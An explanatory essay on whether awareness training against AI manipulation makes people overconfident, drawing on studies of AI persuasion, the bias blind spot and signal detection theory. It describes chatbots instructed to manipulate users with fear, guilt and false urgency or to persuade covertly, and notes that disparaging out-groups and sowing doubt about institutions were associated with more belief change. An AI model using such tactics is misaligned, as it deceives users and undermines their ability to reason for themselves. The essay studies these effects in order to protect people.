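# Does teaching people to spot AI manipulation make them overconfident in their own resistance?

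## Actual resistance and perceived resistance

Awareness training is any lesson, game, video, warning or exercise meant to help people recognise manipulation. Some of it now covers AI systems, which can flatter, pressure and mislead their users. The training is meant to help people resist these tactics, but it may also increase their confidence in their resistance more than it increases the resistance itself. Someone who leaves a course slightly harder to fool but convinced they are nearly immune may check what they are told less often and stay longer in conversations they would be better off ending.

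Manipulation here means influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgment. Persuasion is broader and includes honest argument. Writers on AI disagree about whether persuasion includes manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The broader definition is more convenient because most experiments record only whether a belief changed, and beliefs can change for good or bad reasons.

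People are already being taught to spot AI manipulation. Zeller (2026), in *How to Outsmart an AI*, gives readers of the magazine *Skeptic* a guide to AI-driven scams and remarks that "we are often easier to manipulate than we like to think". Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned people in a few sentences that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. Training against misinformation and fraudulent email has a longer record. Whether such training makes people overconfident matters for ordinary users, for red-teamers, who probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, and for overseers, who must check a system's output or conduct and can reject it.

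### What AI systems can do to beliefs and choices

Misplaced confidence does more harm when AI systems have more influence on people, and in controlled conversations their influence is large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rate it again. The belief shift is the change between the two ratings. Elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

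Much of that advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is a problem for awareness training, because a person can learn to spot every trick on a list and still be persuaded by a large number of plausible claims. The claims don't have to be true, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Belief moved substantially in both directions. Participants who talked to the AI promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than the others rated the debunking AI, and they reported greater trust in AI.

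Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the broadest test of manipulation proper, using their own company's Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health. Each participant first gave a view on a 0–100 scale, such as their support for a policy or the share of a hypothetical sum they would put in a risky fund. About a third then read one-sided flip cards with no AI involved, while the rest talked with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the conversation. In one it was instructed not to deceive, and in the other it was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it,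 for instance by signing a petition or staking a bonus payment.

Among people who initially opposed what the cards or the model promoted, the following shares switched sides, based on the counts Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Domain | One-sided cards, no AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

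Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. In finance, the odds were 327 to 175 with the manipulating AI and 153 to 282 with the cards, an odds ratio of 3.44. The odds ratio was 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for health. Behaviour also differed in finance and public policy. In finance, 62% of participants with the manipulating AI staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, against 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition, against 34%. In health, neither behavioural measure differed reliably between the two groups.

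The cards were themselves one-sided, so these ratios measure what a conversation adds to the cards' influence and understate the total influence on each person. This may partly explain the weak result in health, where the cards took the form of focus group reviews and worked unusually well. Switching sides does not prove that a person was manipulated, since the model could also give sound reasons.

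In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions did not reliably differ in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and sowing doubt about other people and institutions were associated with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons and are weak evidence on their own. Still, a course built around the most conspicuous tactics could mainly prepare people for the least effective ones.

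Akbulut and colleagues measured actual influence but did not ask participants how much they expected to be influenced. Their closing survey did ask for impressions of the chatbot. People who discussed finance with the version instructed to manipulate them gave an average rating of 3.82 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Without an honest chatbot for comparison, we can't tell from that average how many people missed the manipulation, but it doesn't suggest that alarm was widespread.

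Outside the laboratory the effects can be far smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people given the covertly persuasive chatbot never encountered its argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world. The laboratory figures are therefore best treated as estimates of the effect once a persuasive conversation is under way, which is also the situation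 awareness training is supposed to prepare people for.

### The overconfidence gap

Susceptibility is how much a manipulative attempt changes a person's beliefs or actions. Perceived resistance is how well a person thinks they would withstand such an attempt. Researchers can measure susceptibility by comparing ratings or choices before and after the attempt, but they have to ask people about their perceived resistance. To compare the two, researchers need to measure both on the same scale. If a participant's belief shifts by 12 points, researchers can compare that with a predicted shift of 5 points, but not with strong agreement that "I am hard to manipulate."

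Perceived resistance is how well people expect to resist manipulation, and several similar-sounding questions measure something else. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, used 0–100 sliders for belief and for confidence in that belief, before and after the conversation, and a seven-point scale for how manipulative the chatbot had seemed. But people can be sure of a belief while doubting they could defend it, and they can notice manipulation without having predicted whether they would resist it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) comes closer because it measured belief change and felt influence separately. Participants reported about the same influence from the AI whether its tone was highly or moderately confident, although an overconfident tone made them less likely to switch sides. But people report felt influence after a conversation,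 so it doesn't show how well they expect to resist in the next one.

The overconfidence gap is actual susceptibility minus the susceptibility people predict for themselves:

gap = actual shift − predicted shift

A gap of zero means that people, on average, correctly predict how far they will move. A positive gap means they are overconfident, and a negative gap means they are more resistant than they think. The subtraction matters because high confidence can be justified. The encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence* defines being overconfident as being "more confident than one deserves to be", so a person who expects to move by 1 point and does so is not overconfident.

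Training can make people both more resistant to manipulation and more overconfident, as an invented example shows. Suppose untrained people predict that talking to a manipulative chatbot will shift them by 5 points on average, but they shift by 12. They have underestimated the shift by 7 points. Other people take a course first, predict a shift of 1 point, and shift by 9, so they underestimate it by 8. The course reduced the actual shift by 3 points and the predicted shift by 4, which increased overconfidence by 1 point. The table compares this outcome with others, also invented.

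| Invented case | Actual shift | Predicted shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Training raises resistance, and confidence more | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Training raises only confidence | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Training raises both equally | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Training only makes people more modest | 12 | 10 | 2 |

An evaluation that measured only susceptibility would correctly show that, on that measure, two of these courses help and one does nothing. It would miss the harm done by the course that raises only confidence. It would also miss the benefit of the course that makes people more modest, since someone who expects to move by 10 points has good reason to avoid the conversation or ask a friend. An evaluation that measured only the gap would rank the untrained people, with a gap of 7, above the trained people, with a gap of 8, even though the trained people are better protected in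 any given conversation.

Whether the extra overconfidence does harm depends on how it changes people's behavior. Trained people who shift by 9 points instead of 12 keep that benefit as long as they behave as before. If the course also makes them more willing to talk to dubious chatbots, the benefit shrinks. If the shifts simply added up, four conversations at 9 points would move a person as far as three at 12, so one extra conversation for every three would cancel the whole gain. Real shifts probably do not add up so neatly, but the arithmetic shows that a moderate increase in such conversations could cancel a modest improvement in resistance.

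### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student who got three of ten quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answers are accurate. When people are asked for ranges that they are 90% certain contain the right figure, such as the length of the Nile, their ranges contain it less than half the time.

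The overconfidence gap measures overestimation. In the invented example, trained people who predict they will move by 1 point but move by 9 overestimate their resistance. If they also claimed to resist better than untrained people, they would be right, so that claim would not be overplacement. Overprecision would appear in single judgments, for instance if someone felt 95% sure each time they judged a message honest but was right about 70% of the time.

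A survey question of the form "are you harder to manipulate than most people?" therefore cannot stand in for the gap. It may even point the wrong way. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance and yet believe they are worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate themselves and believe they are better. Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about how they did and still worse information about everyone else, so that they fall back on what they expected beforehand. After a quiz, a person's best estimate of their own score is a weighted average:

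estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression of how it went

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. If the quiz was harder than expected, people overestimate their own scores on average. They rely on the expectation even more when estimating other people's scores, so others seem to have done better.

Moore and Healy wrote about quizzes, not manipulation, but their formula suggests why a lesson could so easily inflate confidence. Quiz-takers have some idea which answers they guessed. People who have just talked to a persuasive chatbot may have little sense of how far it moved them, which means a high *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.75 and, for simplicity, that people's impressions are right on average. The untrained people in the example, who expected to move 5 points and moved 12, would afterwards estimate their shift at 6.75. The trained people,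 who expected 1 and moved 9, would estimate theirs at 3. Both groups' estimates move toward the truth, but the trained group would still believe it had held out well. On this account, a lesson directly changes what people expect, and experience corrects that expectation only slowly unless someone shows them their actual scores. How people rank their own objectivity against that of others is a separate question, covered by research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people.

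### Discernment and suspicion

Many evaluations of awareness training ask people to label messages as manipulative or not, instead of measuring whether the messages influence them. The share of manipulative messages that people catch is a poor score by itself, because anyone can catch them all by calling every message manipulative.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the general readiness to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the method. In a test of manipulation, the hit rate *H* is the share of manipulative messages that people call manipulative, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of honest messages that they also call manipulative. The theory assumes that each message produces some degree of suspicion,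 that manipulative messages produce more of it on average, and that people answer "manipulative" whenever their suspicion passes a threshold. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a person tells manipulative items from honest ones, regardless of how suspicious they are in general. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart. Response bias, written *c*, is a person's general leaning towards calling items manipulative or honest. It is 0 for someone who leans neither way and negative for someone who leans towards "manipulative".

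In another invented example, before taking a course, people catch 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flag 30% of honest ones as manipulative. After the course they catch 88%, which would look like an improvement if reported alone, but they also wrongly flag 42% of honest messages.

| Invented test results | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
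| After the course | 88% | 42% | 1.38 | −0.49 |
| After a better course | 88% | 20% | 2.02 | −0.17 |

Discrimination (d′) barely changes, from 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37 to 1.18 + 0.20 = 1.38 (the sums use unrounded values), while response bias (*c*) falls from −0.16 to −0.49. People have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of message apart. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the share of correct answers drops from 75% to 73%. The better course in the last row reaches the same hit rate with fewer false alarms, raising d′ while hardly changing *c*.

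The harm from mere suspicion depends on how common manipulation is. If 100 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, the people in the example catch 80 of them before the course and 88 after it, but the number of honest messages they reject rises from 270 to 378. Rejecting 108 more honest messages to catch eight more manipulative ones might be reasonable where one successful fraud could empty a bank account, but it is a bad tradeoff for someone who relies on an AI system for medical or legal information, most of it sound.

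Lessons and instructions often change only the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. A warning that AI systems may be manipulative could plausibly have the same effect on users, and only a test that includes honest messages can show whether it does. Tests of belief shift need sound arguments for the same reason, because a course that makes people yield less to manipulation and equally less to sound argument has taught them stubbornness. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training, accordingly treats protection as both resistance and discernment.

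As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is free of response bias only if suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of message. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings, but not with simple yes-or-no answers. More important here, d′ and *c* describe recognition, not how far a message moves the person who has judged it or how resistant that person feels. Greater suspicion may still make people feel more resistant. After the first invented course, people who sort 100 manipulative and 100 honest messages flag 130 as manipulative instead of 110, and unless somebody tells them which flags were wrong, they can count all 130 as manipulation they detected.

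## Why people think they are less biased than others

Predicting how well you would resist manipulation means judging your own mind, and people tend to judge their own minds more kindly than other people's. This tendency is called the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross were the first to test for it, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, using neutral words like "effect" and "tendency". The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, they gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

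The students thought they were less biased than a typical stranger, but they didn't claim to be free of bias, since the scale labelled 5 as "somewhat". The gap was smaller when students in the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates, and the first group saw hardly any difference between themselves and one of their own parents. People seem to see bias most readily when they have to imagine the other person.

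Later studies with larger samples found the same tendency, though its size varied. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) both used a scale from 1 to 7. The gap in the table is the average rating of the other person minus the average self-rating.

| Study | Raters | Compared with | Scale | Gap |
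|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, first survey | 24 students | Average American | 1–9 | 1.44 |
| Pronin and colleagues, second survey | 30 students | Average classmate | 1–9 | 0.80 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | 661 online workers | Average American | 1–7 | 1.48 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | 653 adults | Average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.53 |
| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | 404 adults | Average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.48 |

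Mandel and colleagues found gaps of 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations, which are moderate effects. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of the 2002 studies. That replication found a gap of one standard deviation.

Pronin and colleagues also tested how people respond after learning about a bias. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and were asked how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79, 24% said they would score less favorably than they had rated themselves, 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students may really have been better than average, so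 not all of them were wrong to stand by their ratings. Still, most of them had probably just shown the bias, and three-quarters did not apply the description of it to themselves. Much awareness training consists of similar plain descriptions.

In a final experiment, 20 pairs of students took a sham test of social intelligence and received made-up scores, one high and one low in each pair. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than the partner did. All the students then read that people tend to think well of tests they do well on. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in those 15 pairs rated the influence of their partner's score on the partner's opinion at 4.30, and the influence of their own score on their own opinion at 3.57. Most of the difference came from students with high scores judging partners with low ones. A second question, about a "self-protective"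 tendency, showed no reliable difference.

All of these ratings compare oneself with other people, so they bear on overplacement and not on the overconfidence gap.

### Looking inward for signs of bias

In a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), Pronin traces the bias blind spot to the introspection illusion, in which people search their own thoughts for signs of bias and trust what they find, although much influence leaves no trace there. Suppose a woman changes her mind about an investment fund and buys it after talking for ten minutes with a chatbot that sells it. Wondering whether it manipulated her, she remembers weighing reasons but not feeling pushed, so she concludes that the arguments were good. She gives little thought to the fact that she bought what the chatbot was selling, which an onlooker would notice first.

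If a colleague does the same thing, she sees only his behavior, and he seems to have fallen for a sales pitch. Even if he explains his reasons, she gives them less weight than she gave her own. Pronin argues that the illusion therefore comes partly from lacking access to other people's thoughts and partly from considering one's own thoughts better evidence.

Pronin describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that shows how looking inward for bias can fail. Students watched an interview with a lecturer who had an unfamiliar foreign accent and who acted warm in one version of the video and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but the students didn't realize that his manner had affected their opinion, and even claimed that the accent had made them like or dislike him. Users who enjoy talking to a friendly chatbot could make the same mistake,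 believing that they like it because its arguments are sound.

If this account is right, people should exempt themselves mainly from biases they can't notice. The early surveys fit that prediction. Students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, all of which people notice sooner or later. Among 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, Pronin and colleagues found that the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was 0.53 points for biases people seldom become aware of and 0.04 points for biases they do. However, the hidden biases were mostly the more embarrassing ones, so the surveys can't show whether the gap came from lack of awareness or from vanity. The replication that FORRT lists found a gap for noticeable shortcomings too, of about a third of a standard deviation. Manipulation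 is often hard to notice, so on this account people should exempt themselves from it as well.

Pronin and Kugler's *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) tested the mechanism more directly. Participants judged how susceptible either they or other people were to various biases. They also reported how much they had looked for the person's thoughts and motives, and how much they had considered the way people generally behave. Participants relied more on thoughts when judging themselves and more on behaviour when judging others. They also believed that their own thoughts deserved this weight.

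In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for the belief that media sway other people more than oneself. This belief is more relevant to AI manipulation than most of the biases in the surveys because it concerns how messages affect their audience. Scopelliti and colleagues asked about a similar bias, the bandwagon effect, which is believing something because many others do. In their first sample, it had the largest gap of all 14 biases, with participants giving the average American a mean rating of 5.73 and themselves 3.60. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, the bandwagon gap was well above average but not the largest. Believing that others are easier to sway can lead people to support warnings and courses for the public while seeing no need to take a course themselves.

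### The blind-spot scale and what it predicts

Some people have a much larger blind spot than others. To measure the difference, Scopelliti and colleagues wrote 27 descriptions of biases, taking some from Pronin and colleagues, and tried them on 172 online workers. They removed items that repeated a bias or agreed poorly with the rest, which left 14. For each bias, people rate the average American and themselves from 1 to 7, and the score is the average difference:

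blind-spot score = (1/14) × Σ (rating of the average American − rating of oneself)

A score of 0 means a person sees no overall difference between their own bias and other people's. Among 661 further participants, the average score was 1.48. About 85% showed a blind spot across the 14 items, and only one person clearly showed the reverse. Scores were also stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two tests eight days apart.

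In a separate sample, people with high scores on the scale placed themselves higher than others did on easy tasks such as using a computer mouse, but lower on hard ones such as juggling. The scale therefore measures something other than vanity. Moore and Healy attributed a similar pattern to people's poor information about others. Scopelliti and colleagues likewise argue that people with large blind spots start from an impression of themselves and fail to adjust it for what others are like.

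Intelligence doesn't reduce the blind spot. According to Mandel and colleagues, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found larger blind spots among people who scored higher on measures such as college entrance tests and open-minded thinking. Those participants reported their own test results, so Mandel and colleagues gave people a short reasoning test instead. Better reasoners again had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. Scopelliti and colleagues found more mixed results. Blind spots were slightly smaller among people who were better educated or did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, but slightly larger among people who enjoy hard thinking. All these relationships are weak, but none is a reason to trust intelligent people's views of their own objectivity. Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the blind spot either, since forensic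 experts also see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

The blind spot also predicts how people treat advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. After each guess the participants saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

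Someone who first guesses 10 kg, sees another person's guess of 20 kg and settles on 12 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.2. People one standard deviation below the average blind-spot score gave advice a weight of 0.223, while those one standard deviation above gave it 0.164. The difference is small, and neither group gave the advice much weight. Discounting other people's views could help or harm someone talking to a manipulative chatbot. They might also discount the chatbot's views, but they would be slower to listen to a friend who says that something is wrong.

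A further experiment, with 297 people, is the closest to awareness training. About half read a short lesson on the fundamental attribution error, the mistake of explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The lesson gave examples and told readers to consider the situation. The others read an unrelated article. Everyone then answered nine questions that measured the bias itself. The lesson reduced errors among people with blind-spot scores below 2.55, roughly one standard deviation above the average of the earlier, larger sample. It had no reliable effect on people with higher scores. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to training.

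The published regression coefficients suggest a different reading. Among people who had not read the lesson, each additional point on the blind-spot scale went with about 14% fewer errors. Among people who had read it, those with large blind spots made about as many errors as the others. People with large blind spots therefore gained less from the lesson at least partly because they would have made fewer errors without it. The experiment shows that the lesson helped them less, but not that they were unwilling to learn.

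### When people who think they are less biased are right

That result supports an objection to research on the blind spot. Some people really are less biased than average, and noticing this shouldn't count as a blind spot. In the attribution experiment, untrained people who rated themselves as less biased than others did make fewer errors on average.

Mandel and colleagues tested more widely whether people who rate themselves as less biased are right. In their second experiment, people rated their susceptibility to six biases and completed tasks that measured those biases. If the self-ratings were accurate, people with a larger blind spot for a given bias should have shown less of that bias. This was true of the halo effect, in which one attractive quality influences how people judge other qualities, but not reliably true of the other five biases. Better reasoners had larger blind spots,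 and the fact that they were less prone to three of the biases did not explain this. West, Meserve and Stanovich had earlier found little connection between people's blind spots and their actual biases, and Scopelliti and colleagues found none between blind-spot scores and performance on a broad set of decision-making tests. Some people are right that they are less biased than others, but their claim is weak evidence of it.

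In both of Mandel and colleagues' experiments, people compared themselves with the average respondent to the same survey. If everyone had judged correctly and used the scale in the same way, the average self-rating would have equalled the average rating given to that respondent. The two differed by about half a point, so people got something wrong as a group.

The gap between how biased people rate themselves and how biased they rate others, known as the bias blind spot, doesn't show which rating is wrong. A person may judge her own bias correctly and exaggerate everybody else's, which would give her a large blind spot without making her overconfident about resisting manipulation. Someone with no blind spot can also be badly overconfident, if she thinks that nobody, herself included, would fall for a chatbot's flattery.

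### Rival explanations

Later findings also weaken the evidence on introspection. Mandel and colleagues repeated Pronin and Kugler's questions about method but did not find that people switched to relying more on introspection when judging themselves. People said they relied more on general behaviour than on what the person was thinking, both when judging others (4.80 against 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 7) and when judging themselves (4.67 against 4.38). The difference was smaller for themselves, as the theory would predict, but people's relative reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

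This counts against introspection as the main cause, but the test has a weakness. It relies on people's reports of how they reached a judgment, and according to the theory, people are poor at reporting this. Pronin and Kugler's original test relied on the same kind of report, so their result in favour of the theory has the same weakness.

Mandel and colleagues favour an explanation based on how people interpret the survey questions. A typical question begins by stating that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. A cooperative reader accepts this and infers that the average respondent must have the bias. The statement implies nothing definite about the reader, who can answer from personal knowledge. On this view, people rate themselves as less biased than others because they read the survey reasonably, not because they misjudge themselves.

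Two predictions of this account came true. In the first experiment, 74% of people placed the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, while 50% placed themselves there. Self-ratings also varied more than ratings of others. Neither result is decisive. If people see more bias in others for any reason, more of their ratings of others will tend to fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings would vary more anyway, because people differ from one another but all rate the same average respondent. The account also does not easily explain why blind-spot scores were linked to how people used advice about the weight of household objects, since a misleading survey question should not affect that.

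A better test would leave out the statement that people in general show the bias, or ask participants about particular people they know. The ratings of parents in the first Stanford survey favour Mandel and colleagues' view on this point. If they are right, the blind spot does little harm outside the laboratory, and they argue that the effort of training it away would be better spent elsewhere.

### Teaching people about their own blind spot

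A lesson can shrink the blind spot without reducing bias. Suppose someone rates his own bias at 3 and other people's at 5, takes a course, and then rates both at 5. His blind spot has disappeared, but a persuasive chatbot may sway him as much as before. A course can also reduce people's bias without shrinking their blind spot, if they know they have become less biased and rate themselves lower.

Pronin and Kugler tried to correct people's reliance on introspection. Their participants read a short article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about classic experiments on automatic behaviour and the dangers of introspection. It stressed that people are unaware of such influences on their behaviour. In what seemed to be a separate study, the readers then showed a smaller blind spot than a control group, according to *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* (Bessarabova, Piercy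 and colleagues, 2016). Unlike the one-paragraph description that failed with the Stanford students, the article explained why looking inward and finding no bias proves so little. Pronin and Kugler measured how people rated themselves and others, which does not show whether they became any less biased.

Bessarabova and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people to be fair had little effect or strengthened their existing views. They suggest that such a warning prompts people to search their memory for times when they were biased. Because bias leaves few traces, people would find few examples and become more certain that they are objective. A course that asks people to recall when an AI system last manipulated them could increase their confidence in the same way.

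Bessarabova and colleagues therefore built a video game to show players their own mistakes. Players act as intelligence analysts who must work out who is planning a terrorist attack, where and how. Players who jump to conclusions lose points and can fail the mission. One version of the game just rewarded unbiased choices, while another also explained the biases and quizzed players on them. The first experiment had 703 students, and two more had 620 and 626. Before and after playing, and again eight weeks later, the students rated themselves and others as in the earlier surveys. They also took a three-question test on recognising the blind spot in written scenarios.

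| Experiment and measure | Before | After last game | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, blind spot | 2.76 | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| First, knowledge (0–3) | 1.04 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| Second, blind spot | 2.64 | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| Second, knowledge (0–3) | 1.04 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Third, blind spot (different items) | 6.16 | 4.57 | 3.67 |
| Third, knowledge (0–3) | 1.69 | 1.79 | 1.43 |

The blind spot shrank by around 40% in each experiment and stayed smaller for eight weeks, although participants lost most or all of the knowledge they had gained. In the first experiment, explaining the biases improved knowledge more than the game's rewards alone, but did not reduce the blind spot any further. A quiz on definitions at the end of a course may therefore be a poor measure of how students see themselves.

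The decline in the blind spot is hard to interpret because every group played some version of the game, and no group only answered the questions. Some of the change may have come from answering similar questions three or four times rather than from playing. Many students also dropped out before the last survey, including about a third in the last experiment. Bessarabova and colleagues measured ratings and knowledge but did not report whether players became less biased.

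Scopelliti and colleagues mention a related programme that reduced the blind spot by as much as 39%. It used a form of demonstrated vulnerability, giving people critical feedback after situations in which they could show the bias. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a game and a video covering the blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias (seeking evidence for what one already believes). They measured errors as well as self-ratings. Both kinds of training reduced bias, the game by more, and some of the benefit lasted at least two months. This is better evidence than a change in self-ratings alone, but resisting someone who is actively trying to exploit these biases is harder than avoiding them in one's own reasoning.

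Making people doubt their ability to resist persuasion may also make them easier to persuade. Bessarabova and colleagues describe an experiment by Tormala, Clarkson and Petty (2006), who led participants to believe that they had argued weakly against a persuasive message. The participants became less certain of their attitudes and easier to persuade the next time. The game's designers hoped to use this effect to make players more receptive to training, but a manipulator could use it too. Although overestimating their resistance makes people careless, suddenly losing confidence in it may leave them less convinced of the views they need to defend.

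Some remedies do not depend on people judging themselves correctly. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a guide for psychology lecturers, reports that Pronin and Hazel (2023) consider the blind spot difficult to eradicate. Alongside education, the guide suggests hiding job candidates' political affiliations from interviewers and having interviewers commit to their criteria in advance. A person using a chatbot could similarly write down beforehand how much to spend, or what evidence would justify a change of mind. They could then compare the outcome with what they wrote instead of relying on a memory of having thought it through.

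## From noticing manipulation to resisting it

Someone who writes down a spending limit before talking to a chatbot may find afterwards that she went well over it. She then knows that something influenced her, but not how much of the change to undo. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke use the term "mental contamination" for an unwanted influence on a judgment or feeling. To remove it, they argue, people must notice the influence, want to correct it, know which way and how far it pushed them, and be able to adjust their response. If any of these conditions is not met, some or all of the influence can remain.

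Most awareness training addresses the first condition. A course can describe flattery, false urgency and one-sided evidence well enough for people to recognise them in a conversation. But people who recognise a tactic may still think it has no effect on them, and they can't tell from a description of it how much it has influenced them.

### Correcting for an influence

Suppose a man asks an insurer's chatbot how much life insurance he needs. On his own, he would have said $200,000, but the chatbot asks whether $500,000 would be enough, and he settles on $350,000. This is anchoring, which Wilson, Houston and colleagues describe as the effect that considering an arbitrary value has on people's answers.

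If he has taken a course, he may recognise the trick but decide that it didn't work on him, in which case he will leave his answer alone. If he does want to correct it, he knows to lower it but not by how much, because he never formed the estimate of $200,000. He could take off $50,000 and still be $100,000 too high, or take off $250,000 and end up $100,000 too low. If the price is about to go up, he may not work out a correction at all.

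Even noticing manipulation is harder than it sounds. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people can be unaware of what influenced them, unaware that their response changed, or unaware that the one caused the other. A user could remember a chatbot's compliments and know that she changed her mind, yet never connect the two. Lists of manipulation tactics help people notice a tactic but do much less to help them recognize that it changed their minds.

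The size of the influence is harder still, since *Debiasing Decisions* notes that people are generally unaware how biased they are. Someone who corrects a judgment can only take away the influence he believes was there:

remaining influence = actual influence − believed influence

When people correct for an influence by subtracting their estimate of it, the part they underestimated remains. This remainder is calculated the same way as the overconfidence gap. In the invented example from the first section, trained people expected a chatbot to move them by 1 point and it moved them by 9. If they still believed afterwards that it had moved them by 1 point and corrected for that, 8 points would remain. The untrained people, who expected 5 points and moved by 12, would be left with 7. The course made people more resistant during the conversation, but the trained group would be slightly worse off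 after both groups had tried to correct themselves. Few people may correct themselves this deliberately.

Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), survey experiments that drew people's attention to something likely to bias them. In some the bias disappeared, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. Overcorrection can happen with priming. People primed to think of kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but when they realise that the idea came up for arbitrary reasons, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without priming. Similarly, a user who notices a chatbot flattering her might reject its sound advice along with the flattery.

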